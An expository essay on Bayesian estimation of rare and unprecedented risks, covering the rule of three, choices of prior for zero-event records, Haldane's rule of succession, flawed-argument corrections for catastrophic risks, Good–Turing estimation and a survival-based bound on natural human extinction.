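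Researchers have recently asked language models for priors. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) used a language model to suggest priors for the coefficients of simple predictive models. These priors gave substantially lower errors than uninformative ones when data were scarce. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked three language models for priors in two regressions, one on heart disease and one on concrete strength. The models got the direction of every relationship right, but many of their more informative priors were too narrow and agreed poorly with the data. Both studies dealt with ordinary regression coefficients, for which data can expose a bad prior fairly quickly, so they provide little evidence about how well a language model can judge the chance of an unprecedented event.

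### Whether shared data remove disagreement

Two experts can have different priors even after careful elicitation, and critics regard this as arbitrary. Subjectivists often reply that the disagreement is temporary, citing a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem for two people, whom we can call Paul and Quentin, who observe the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule. If Quentin gives zero probability to every event that Paul gives zero probability, then Quentin is certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero. If the reverse also holds, so that neither has ruled out anything the other considers possible, Paul is certain of it too. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian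 Decision Theory*, describes such people as rational and "not too opinionated".

The theorem also requires countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinitely many incompatible events. De Finetti and Savage both argued that rational belief doesn't require it, so a defense of their approach based on the theorem relies on an assumption they considered optional.

Two people can fail the condition on zero probabilities even when both give some probability to every finite record. Suppose Paul is sure that p is exactly 1% and Quentin is sure that it is exactly 2%. Paul is certain that the frequency will approach 1% in the long run, which Quentin considers impossible, so no amount of data will bring them to agree. Miller and Sanchirico found that two priors drawn at random from all possible priors over endless sequences, under a broad definition of random, have no chance of merging,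 even on predictions of the next observation.

However, people do not draw their priors at random. Two analysts satisfy the condition if they both consider the trials exchangeable and their priors are continuous curves that are positive for every p between 0 and 1. All Beta priors with positive a and b are of this kind. The theorem is therefore a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness when people agree on the model and have plenty of data.

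With limited data, shared evidence can drive people further apart. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, two polling experts give a party a 42% and a 58% chance of winning an election. They then learn which candidates won the two parties' primaries. The first expert thinks the party has chosen its weaker candidate and lowers her estimate to 33%, while the second thinks it has chosen its stronger one and raises his to 67%. Both have followed Bayes' rule. A near miss at a chemical plant could divide engineers in the same way, if those who already thought an accident unlikely took it as proof that the safeguards worked and those who were more worried took it as a sign that an accident was close.

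The theorem also makes convergence certain only in the judgment of the people concerned. Belot (2013) points out that, for some problems, any Bayesian is sure beforehand that she will converge to the truth, yet would fail to do so on a large family of possible data sequences.

The merging theorem does not cover an endless record without events, because every Beta prior with positive a and b gives such a record zero probability. Suppose one analyst uses the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and another uses Kerman's neutral prior, Beta(1/3, 1/3). After a long run of n trials without an event, both think an event on the next trial is very unlikely. But the first gives a probability of about 50% to another n trials without an event, and the second gives about 79%. This gap remains however large n becomes. If the record had contained five events, the probabilities of another n trials without an event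 would have been about 1.6% and 2.5%.

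## Updating on no events, one event or a few

The effect of a prior is easiest to see on a single small record. In the original example of the new contrast agent, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), none of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction. The old agent's risk of such a reaction is 0.15%.

None of the 167 patients given the new agent had a reaction, so the observed frequency is zero. The usual confidence interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, doesn't help because the estimated standard error is also zero. But if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in that many patients.

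### The rule of three

If each patient has a risk p, the chance that n patients all escape a reaction is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The upper 95% confidence limit is the risk at which a record with no reactions would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − exp(log(0.05)/n)

Since log(0.05) is −2.996, and 1 − exp(−x) is slightly less than x when x is small, the limit is just under 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. For 167 patients it gives 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. The approximation is close even in small samples. With 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact limit is 14%.

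The 5% is a convention. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a collection match a description, uses 10% instead, so its limit is 2.3/n. For the contrast agent, that limit would be 1.4%, and using 1% would raise it to 2.7%.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation. They call it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on a single such series.

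Chang (2026) stresses in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that no finite record can support the claim that a risk is zero. A long enough record can still support the claim that the risk is below some small value, and solving the same equation for n gives the required length. To show with 95% confidence that the new agent is safer than the old one, doctors would need 1,996 patients in a row without a reaction.

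Whatever the true risk, the rule sets a limit below it at most 5% of the time. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the risk is below 1.8%, but a probability for the risk itself requires a prior. The uniform prior happens to give that same 95% probability, but under the Jeffreys prior the 95th percentile is 1.1%. Kerman's "rule of three halves" for his neutral prior is roughly 1.5/n, which gives 0.9%.

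The 3/n limit applies to the underlying risk, but the number of reactions among future patients also varies by chance. It would therefore be another misreading to conclude that at most three of the next 167 patients will have a reaction. Under the uniform prior, after n trials with no events, where n is large, the next n trials contain no events with a probability of about 1/2, one with 1/4, two with 1/8 and so on. The chance of at most three is then 15/16, or 93.75%, which is below 95%. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a rule of four for limiting the number of future events.

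The limit is also valid only for a single reaction that the doctors had in mind beforehand. Suppose the agent has 20 unrelated side effects, each with a risk of 1.8%. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them will not appear in any of the 167 patients, and the rule's upper limit for that side effect will then be at or below its true risk. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) covers limits that must hold for many unseen outcomes at once.

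### Six priors and one empty record

A radiologist deciding which agent to give the next patient needs the predictive probability of a reaction. With a Beta(a, b) prior and no events in n patients, that probability is a/(a + b + n). The uniform prior gives 1/169, the Jeffreys prior 0.5/168 and the neutral prior 0.33/167.67. The expert who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and whose answers fitted Beta(0.042, 27.96), would get 0.042/195.

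A log-uniform prior, with density proportional to 1/p, gives equal weight to each tenfold range of risk, so a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 is as plausible as one between 1% and 10%. The analyst has to exclude risks below some cutoff c, because 1/p has infinite weight near zero. After n patients without a reaction, the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ/p, and its mean is

∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ [(1 − p)ⁿ/p] dp

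with both integrals running from c to 1. For a very small c, the upper integral is about 1/(n + 1). The lower one equals log(1/c) before any patients. The first patient without a reaction reduces it by about 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on. The predictive probability is therefore approximately

1/(n + 1) ÷ [log(1/c) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)]

For 167 patients the sum in the brackets is 5.70. With a cutoff at one in a million, log(1/c) is 13.82, and the answer is 1/168 divided by 8.12, or 0.073%. With a cutoff at one in a trillion, log(1/c) is 27.63, and the answer is 0.027%.

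| Prior | Chance of a reaction before any patients | After 167 patients with no reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.59% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 50% | 0.30% |
| Neutral, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 50% | 0.20% |
| Log-uniform above one in a million | 7.2% | 0.073% |
| Log-uniform above one in a trillion | 3.6% | 0.027% |
| Elicited, Beta(0.042, 27.96) | 0.15% | 0.022% |

The highest estimate is 27 times the lowest. The old agent's known risk lies between them, at about a quarter of the highest and seven times the lowest, so the choice of prior decides which agent looks safer. The log-uniform estimates differ by a factor of 2.7 because of the lower cutoff, which nobody could check. Few doctors have an opinion on whether the risk could be as low as one in a billion, and data from 167 patients provide no evidence about it.

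The estimate depends on the strength of the prior as well as its mean. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* keeps the mean at 0.15% and varies the strength, a + b, from 1 to 5,000. After 167 patients with no events, the 95th percentile varies substantially across these priors but never exceeds 0.4%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three. The predictive probability ranges from 0.0009% for the weakest prior to 0.145% for the strongest. An analyst who is less sure of the 0.15% therefore gets a much lower estimate, because observing no events pulls a weaker prior further toward zero.

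### Why more quiet trials do not close the gap

One might hope that a longer record would bring the estimates together. For two analysts with priors Beta(a₁, b₁) and Beta(a₂, b₂), the ratio of their predictive probabilities after n trials without an event is

(a₁/a₂) × (a₂ + b₂ + n)/(a₁ + b₁ + n)

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1, because n makes up almost all of both its numerator and denominator. The ratio therefore approaches a₁/a₂, which equals 1 only if the analysts started with the same number of virtual events. The table compares the uniform prior with the elicited one.

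| Patients without a reaction | Uniform prior | Elicited prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 667 | 333 |
| 167 | 1 in 169 | 1 in 4,643 | 27.5 |
| 1,670 | 1 in 1,672 | 1 in 40,429 | 24.2 |
| 16,700 | 1 in 16,702 | 1 in 398,286 | 23.8 |

The early patients greatly reduce the disagreement, because the uniform prior began with an even chance of a reaction, which the data quickly ruled out. After that, both estimates fall by nearly the same proportion. The next 16,533 patients reduce the ratio between them only from 27.5 to 23.8, and its limit is 1/0.042, also about 23.8.

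The absolute gap between the two analysts' estimates shrinks from more than half a percentage point after 167 patients to less than a hundredth of a point after 16,700. By then, a single patient choosing between agents can reasonably ignore either estimate. The difference still matters to a health service that plans to give the agent to ten million people, because even after 16,700 patients without a reaction, one analyst would expect about 600 serious reactions and the other about 25.

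Under the log-uniform priors, the ratio between the two cutoffs' estimates grows with the record, from 2.0 before any patients to 2.7 after 167 and 4.4 after 10,000. Each patient without an event shifts weight towards lower risks, and the prior with the lower cutoff includes low risks that the other excludes. Once the record is much longer than a million patients, the estimate from the higher cutoff levels off just above one in a million, while the other continues to fall.

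Kerman observes that with no events, the likelihood provides no evidence that the rate differs from zero, so all such evidence has to come from the prior. The likelihood (1 − p)ⁿ is highest at p = 0 and nearly flat for risks well below 1/n. For example, the chance of seeing no events in 167 patients is 98.3% if the risk is 1 in 10,000 and 99.99998% if it is 1 in a billion. Data with no events can rule out high risks but hardly distinguish among low ones, so the predictive probability depends on how the prior spreads its weight among the low risks.

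### What the first event changes

If patient 168 has a serious reaction, each analyst adds one event, and the predictive probability for patient 169 becomes (a + 1)/(a + b + 168).

| Prior | Before the reaction | After the reaction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.59% | 1.18% | 2.0 times |
| Jeffreys | 0.30% | 0.89% | 3.0 times |
| Neutral | 0.20% | 0.79% | 4.0 times |
| Log-uniform above one in a million | 0.073% | 0.59% | 8 times |
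| Log-uniform above one in a trillion | 0.027% | 0.59% | 22 times |
| Elicited | 0.022% | 0.53% | 25 times |

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates falls from 27-fold to 2.2-fold. Adding patients without a reaction could not have narrowed it this much, however many there were. In a long record, a first event multiplies the estimate by about (a + 1)/a, where a is the number of virtual events in the prior, so the analysts with the fewest virtual events revise their estimates most. All six estimates are now well above the old agent's 0.15%, so the analysts also agree that the old agent looks safer.

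The likelihood again explains the change. The probability of a reaction in patient 168 after 167 patients without one is p(1 − p)¹⁶⁷, which is nearly proportional to p for small risks. The new record is therefore about 98,000 times as probable if the risk is 1 in 10,000 as it is if the risk is one in a billion. With the elicited prior, the probability that the risk is below one in a million falls from 71% before the reaction to about 0.01% after it. The cutoff in the log-uniform priors also stops mattering, because multiplying 1/p by p leaves a flat curve, and the very low risks that either cutoff admitted no longer carry much weight.

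After r events in a long record, the ratio between two analysts' estimates approaches (a₁ + r)/(a₂ + r). For the uniform and elicited priors, this ratio is 1.9 after one event, 1.5 after two, 1.2 after five and 1.1 after ten. It depends almost entirely on the number of events, so it is about the same whether ten events took 10,000 trials or a million.

In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook works out the same change for intervals. If the first event comes on the Nth trial, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% interval from about 0.1/N to 4.7/N. For a first reaction in patient 168, that is 0.06% to 2.7%. Cook finds this interval about 50% wider than the one before the event, which runs from 0 to 3/N and comes from the rule of three. If one instead uses the Jeffreys prior both times, leaving out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, the earlier upper limit is about 2.5/N and the interval becomes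 about 80% wider after the event. One event therefore brings the analysts' estimates much closer together but still leaves each analyst quite unsure of the risk.

It can take many event-free trials to offset a first event. The analyst with the uniform prior would return to the earlier estimate of 0.59% after another 168 patients without a reaction. The analyst with the elicited prior would need about 4,640 to return to their own earlier estimate. This analyst might also reconsider the prior before using the new estimate, since under that prior the chance of a reaction in patient 168 was only 1 in 4,643.

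### Casey's positive test

James Smith, one of the statisticians who worked on the contrast-agent example, faced the same problem when his newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare enzyme deficiency in an experimental screening programme. The deficiency affects perhaps 1 in 250,000 babies and can be fatal without treatment. The programme had screened about 13,000 newborns, and Casey's was its first positive result. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) describe how they estimated the chance that she had the deficiency.

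Let d be the prevalence of the disorder, s the chance that an affected baby tests positive and f the chance that a healthy baby does. By Bayes' rule,

P(disorder | positive) = ds ÷ [ds + (1 − d)f]

Because the disorder is so rare, Casey's chance of having it depends almost entirely on f. No false positives had been seen in 13,000 tests. If f is zero, every positive result is correct, and Casey certainly has the disorder. If f is 1 in 13,000, her chance is 4.9%. If f is 3 in 13,000, the upper limit given by the rule of three, her chance is 1.7%. (*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* prints 1.8%, but the same inputs give 1.7%.) A 95% confidence interval for f therefore implies a chance anywhere from 1.7% to 100%, which is of little use to a parent. Changing s has far less effect. Lowering it from 100% to 90% reduces the 4.9% only to 4.5%.

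Smith and his coauthors talked to the researchers who had developed the test and settled on a Beta(1, 999) prior for f, with a mean of 1 in 1,000. After 13,000 tests without a false positive, the posterior mean was 1 in 14,000. With this value, the formula gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy. That outcome was likely under both the 5.3% and the 1.7% estimates, so it doesn't show which was better.

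They also tried other priors. Someone more confident in the figure of 1 in 1,000, as if they had seen ten false positives in 10,000 tests, would have a posterior mean of 1 in 2,300, which gives Casey a chance of about 0.9%. Someone who started from 1 in 4,000, but with less confidence, would have a posterior mean of 1 in 30,000, which gives her a chance of about 11%. Replacing Beta(1, 999) with the uniform prior changes the answer only from 5.3% to 4.9%, even though the uniform prior implies that, on average, half of all healthy babies would test positive. Both priors have one virtual event, and the 998 extra virtual non-events in Beta(1, 999) make little difference after 13,000 tests. The Jeffreys prior, with half a virtual event, gives 9.4%.

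One earlier false positive would have cut Casey's chance from 5.3% to 2.7%. Her own result turned out to be false, so the next baby to test positive would have had roughly the lower chance. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest that testing centres publish running counts of false positives, so that doctors do not rely on an outdated rate. Once a test has produced 100 false positives in 1.3 million tests, one more would hardly change the estimate, and neither would the choice among reasonable priors. But a very specific test for a rare disorder may take many years to reach that count.

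### Upper bounds as inputs

Analysts often choose an upper limit to be cautious, but whether a high value is cautious depends on how it will be used. In Casey's case, an upper limit on the false-positive rate, f, lowers the estimated chance of disease to about a third of the figure from the posterior mean. A doctor who relied on that lower figure might decide against follow-up tests that the better estimate would justify. A doctor worried about missing a sick baby would therefore want a low value of f, while a hospital planning how many healthy families it will alarm may well want a high one.

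Winkler and Smith (2004), in *On Uncertainty in Medical Testing*, prove that the posterior mean is the right input for a single patient if uncertainty about the prevalence is independent of uncertainty about the test. The chance that a baby is healthy and tests positive is (1 − d)f, where f is the false positive rate. If f is uncertain, averaging this product over the possible values of f gives (1 − d) times the mean of f. The spread of f's distribution affects how much one would learn from more tests, but it doesn't change the probability for this baby.

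A positive result is itself evidence about f. A test with almost no false positives would rarely flag a baby at all, so a positive result makes a higher false-positive rate more likely. Several readers of the earlier papers had proposed a calculation that leaves this out. They would work out the chance of disease for every possible value of f and then average the results, using the distribution of f from before the positive test. For Casey this gives 14% instead of the correct 5%.

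A simplified case shows the error. Suppose that f is either zero or 1 in 7,000, with equal probability, so that its mean is again 1 in 14,000. A positive result then implies a 100% chance of disease if f is zero and a 2.7% chance if f is 1 in 7,000, and the proposed average is 51%. Now suppose we screen 250 million babies under each assumption, with a test that detects every sick baby. Each group contains 1,000 sick babies, who all test positive. There are no false positives if f is zero, but about 35,700 healthy babies also test positive if f is 1 in 7,000. Across both groups, 2,000 of the roughly 37,700 babies who test positive are sick, so the chance of disease given a positive result is 5.3%.

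A forecast covering several patients who share the same unknown risk needs the whole posterior distribution, not just its mean. After 167 patients without a reaction to the contrast agent, the uniform prior gives a mean risk of 0.59%. Treating that as the known risk gives a 0.3% chance of no reaction in the next 1,000 patients. Averaging over the whole posterior gives 168/1,168, or 14%, because the risk may be much lower than its mean, in which case all 1,000 patients could easily avoid a reaction. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends reporting the full distribution, from which each user can take the quantity their decision requires.

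Combining several upper limits makes the distortion worse. If an accident happens only when two independent safeguards both fail, and each has passed 167 tests without a failure, multiplying the two upper limits of 1.8% gives about 1 in 3,100. With independent uniform priors, the probability that both fail on the next occasion is the product of the two posterior means, or about 1 in 28,600. The first figure is nine times as high, and it is no longer a 95% limit. With a third such safeguard, the product of the limits would be 28 times the product of the means.

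## Allowing for impossibility, faulty models and survivorship

The new contrast agent may be unable to cause a serious reaction. The uniform prior, like every Beta prior with positive a and b, does not allow for this, because it assigns zero probability to p = 0. No matter how many patients go without a reaction, the analyst will remain certain that a long enough series would include one.

### Haldane's rule of succession

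Between 1919 and 1923, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys developed the idea of giving a general law some prior probability of its own. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) describes how Haldane made this idea easier to use in calculations in 1932 by proposing a prior that puts a lump of probability on one exact value and spreads the rest over a range.

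For an event that has never happened, the exact value is zero. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 1/2 to the event being impossible and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over all chances from 0 to 1. If the event is impossible, n trials without it have a probability of 1. If it is possible, averaging (1 − p)ⁿ over the flat part of the prior gives 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule,

P(possible | n trials without the event) = [1/2 × 1/(n + 1)] ÷ [1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

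If the event is possible, Laplace's rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. Multiplying the two gives

P(event on the next trial) = 1/(n + 2)²

Wagenmakers and colleagues call this Haldane's rule of succession. After 100 trials without the event, it gives a chance of 1 in 10,404, while Laplace's rule gives 1 in 102. Haldane's estimate falls with the square of the record's length because each trial without the event makes impossibility more probable and also lowers the estimated chance of the event if it is possible.

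After ten sunrises, Haldane's prior gives eleven more in a row a probability of 23/24, or 96%, instead of the flat prior's 1/2.

The half is a convention, and other weights are possible. If the prior weight on impossibility is z, the chance of an event on the next trial becomes

(1 − z) ÷ [(n + 2)(zn + 1)]

Haldane's own paper has 1 in place of 1 − z. Wagenmakers and colleagues think this was a misprint, since the 1 would give the event a positive chance even for someone certain it was impossible.

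| Prior weight on impossibility | After 100 trials without the event | After 10,000 trials without the event |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 102 | 1 in 10,002 |
| 1% | 1 in 206 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,247 | 1 in 11 million |
| 50% | 1 in 10,404 | 1 in 100 million |
| 90% | 1 in 92,820 | 1 in 900 million |

After a long record without the event, even a 1% prior weight on the event being impossible reduces the estimated probability about a hundredfold. As such a record grows, the ratio between the estimates of two analysts with different Beta priors settles to a constant, but it keeps growing if only one of them allows for impossibility.

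Part of this effect comes from the flat half of the prior, which puts most of its weight on frequent events and so fits a record with none poorly. Suppose an engineer replaces that half with Beta(1, 99) because she expects the event to be rare if it is possible at all. A record of 100 quiet trials then raises the probability of impossibility from 50% to only 67%, compared with 99% under Haldane's prior, and the chance of the event on the next trial is 1 in 602. A short record does little to distinguish an impossible event from a rare one, because both would produce much the same record.

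A single event rules out impossibility. If it comes on trial 101, the analyst with Haldane's prior then follows Laplace's rule and gives trial 102 a chance of 2/103, about 200 times the estimate before the event. An analyst who used Laplace's rule from the start would only about double their estimate.

In his own example, which came from genetics, Haldane could justify the weight by counting chromosomes. The Chinese primrose has twelve pairs of roughly equal size, so two genes chosen at random lie on different chromosomes with a probability of 11/12. If they do, new combinations of the two traits appear in half the seedlings on average. If the genes share a chromosome, the average can be anywhere from zero to a half. Haldane supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings had new combinations, and calculated that the probability that the genes were on different chromosomes fell from 92% to 2.8%. Someone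 who assigns a prior probability to a new kind of accident being impossible usually has nothing comparable to count.

Wagenmakers and colleagues apply Haldane's rule to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. Haldane's rule would put the chance that the next even number is an exception at about 1 in 4 × 10³⁶, and Laplace's rule at 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸. It is a serious hypothesis here that exceptions are impossible, because a proof may exist. But every number checked is smaller than every number left unchecked, so neither formula is reliable if exceptions occur only among very large numbers.

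### Cromwell's rule

Giving an event a probability of exactly zero is a much stronger claim than giving some weight to the idea that it is impossible. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so no evidence can change such a prior.

Suppose one chemist puts the probability that a mixture can explode at one in a billion and another puts it at zero. Three independent tests each produce a result that is 10,000 times as probable if the mixture can explode. Together, the results multiply the first chemist's odds by a trillion, to about 1,000 to 1 in favour, but the second chemist's probability is still zero. Likewise, someone who starts out certain of a claim cannot lose confidence in it.

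The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the leaders of the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

The uniform prior also breaks Cromwell's rule, since it gives zero probability to the event being impossible (p = 0). No prior can follow the rule for every value of p, because there are infinitely many values and the total probability is limited to 1. The analyst has to decide beforehand which exact values get positive probability. Zero is the obvious candidate when an event has never happened.

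Readers who think hardly anything is strictly impossible can treat the lump of prior probability at zero as standing for chances too small to show up in any realistic record, such as one in a trillion. This hardly changes the calculations until the estimate approaches one in a trillion, where it stops falling.

### When the risk calculation may be wrong

Scientific reports sometimes conclude that a disaster is impossible, or nearly so. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a conclusion holds only if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument,

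P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report provides only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose it calculates a risk of one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, the reader could be 99.9% sure that the argument had been flawed.

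The adjustment matters only when the calculated risk is very small. Adding one in a million to a risk of 10% makes no practical difference.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built on it may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

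Error rates in research and medicine give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital studies suggest that staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a miscalculation could kill the patient. Ord and colleagues conclude that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. But only flaws that change the conclusion matter here, and those are less common than flaws in general.

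Their example from particle physics illustrates the difference. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people worried that it could produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and an error rate of just 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified what they considered a gap in the argument. Their new calculation lowered the bound to one in a trillion per year.

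The result therefore depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. This is essentially the probability one would have assigned without the argument, so the problem of choosing a prior returns. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this probability should be for a particle collider. If it were one in a billion in the example above, the correction would disappear.

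Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a flaw could just as easily have made the calculated risk too high as too low. They reply that when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. This implies that the estimate should be corrected upward, but it doesn't establish by how much.

For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, "Probing the Improbable" works backwards from a limit on the acceptable risk. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a probability of about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The paper argues that anyone who chooses such a low value should have to defend it. A physicist could reply that 0.15% is a very high risk for a process with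 no known way of doing harm. This disagreement is about a prior, and finding no error in the safety report would not settle it.

This problem is worst for very small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have not published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put it below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that his reasoning is wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it is. The total probability is then about 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times the stated figure. It would be almost the same if he had said 10⁻²⁰ instead.

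More decimal places therefore add little, but a second, independent argument can help a lot. Mangano and Steven Giddings used several in a 2008 analysis of the LHC. They first argued that any black hole would decay almost at once. They then argued that one that didn't decay would probably keep its electric charge, and that cosmic rays would already have exposed the Earth to charged black holes. Finally, if black holes were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would have produced them in dense stars. Any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago, yet we still see the stars. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. The real figure is probably higher, because the arguments share some physics and the same two authors.

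Critics have also asked whether this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out that it would destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known mechanism by which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. They also apply their method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take reports at face value, the remaining 10% would raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

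### Kinds of event nobody has imagined

The Castle Bravo designers could have put a probability on the lithium reaction if they had thought of it. De Morgan's rule and the family of rules in Zabell's *Predicting the Unpredictable* reserve some probability for kinds of event that nobody has considered, but someone has to choose how much. The Good–Turing estimate is an attempt to get that amount from the data.

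I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, whose statistical assistant he had been during the Second World War. If N observations include n₁ kinds that appear exactly once, then

P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ n₁/N

We can see why by shuffling the N observations and looking at the last one. It is new only if no other observation is of the same kind. That is true of n₁ of the N observations, and each is equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last one is new is n₁/N. One more observation should have about the same chance of being new.

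Suppose the naturalist in Zabell's example has made 100 sightings of ten species. The Good–Turing estimate is 4% if she has seen four of the species only once, and zero if she has seen every species at least twice. De Morgan's rule gives 0.9% in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the sightings are divided among the species. The Good–Turing estimate uses more of the evidence, but an estimate of zero is no more believable here than it was for a side effect that none of 20 patients had. The naturalist again needs a prior to avoid it.

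A safety inspector could use the method on industrial accidents. If five of 50 accidents at similar plants each had a cause seen in no other accident, there would be about a 10% chance that the next accident had a new cause. This assumes that another accident happens, so the inspector would need to multiply it by the accident rate to estimate how often accidents with new causes occur.

The analogy with species is weaker for new hazards to a whole society. Shuffling the observations makes sense only if their order does not matter, as is roughly true for animals in a stable forest, but new technologies create hazards that did not exist before. A complete list of the causes of death in wars before 1945 would have given no warning of the atomic bomb, however many of those causes had appeared only once. *Extinction of the human species* says that further breakthroughs could make more devastating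 weapons possible, and that technology could also cause disasters by accident.

The estimate also depends on how finely one divides accidents into kinds. An inspector who recorded every detail would find no two accidents alike and put the chance of a new kind at 100%, while one who used only the categories "human error" and "equipment failure" would put it at zero. Biologists can disagree about where to draw the line between species, but they have far better grounds for their categories than anyone has for categories of catastrophe.

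Richard Price had considered an extreme version of this problem in his appendix to Bayes's essay. He argued that the first sighting of a new phenomenon shows only that it is possible, and that we can begin to calculate its chance only when it happens again. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that one can model his idea with a distribution in which some outcomes recur and others come from a continuous range, where no value ever appears twice. If hazards are like this, some will only ever happen once. The Good–Turing method can estimate how often such hazards turn up, but not how severe they will be. A hazard that would kill everyone cannot appear in any list of past hazards, because nobody would survive to record it.

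### The bound on natural extinction

Humanity's survival is evidence about the total risk of extinction from natural hazards, including asteroids, volcanoes, disease and causes nobody has identified, so this risk can be assessed without listing every kind of hazard. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record of survival to set an upper bound on the annual risk.

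"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes a constant extinction rate of μ per year, so the probability of surviving for t years is exp(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the paper concludes that the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%. The rule of three uses the same calculation with a 5% chance of survival and gives a rate of 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000.

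The result also depends on when the record starts.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual risk at which survival has a 10% chance | Annual risk at which survival has a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
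| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row gives the lowest limits, but it concerns the survival of a lineage rather than a species. Several other species of *Homo* died out during those two million years. If their fate is relevant to ours, it may not be safe to treat the whole period as extinction-free.

Forecasting from the record again requires a prior. The 200,000-year record gives about a 1 in 200,000 chance of natural extinction in the coming year if the prior adds one virtual event, and about 1 in 400,000 if it adds half a virtual event.

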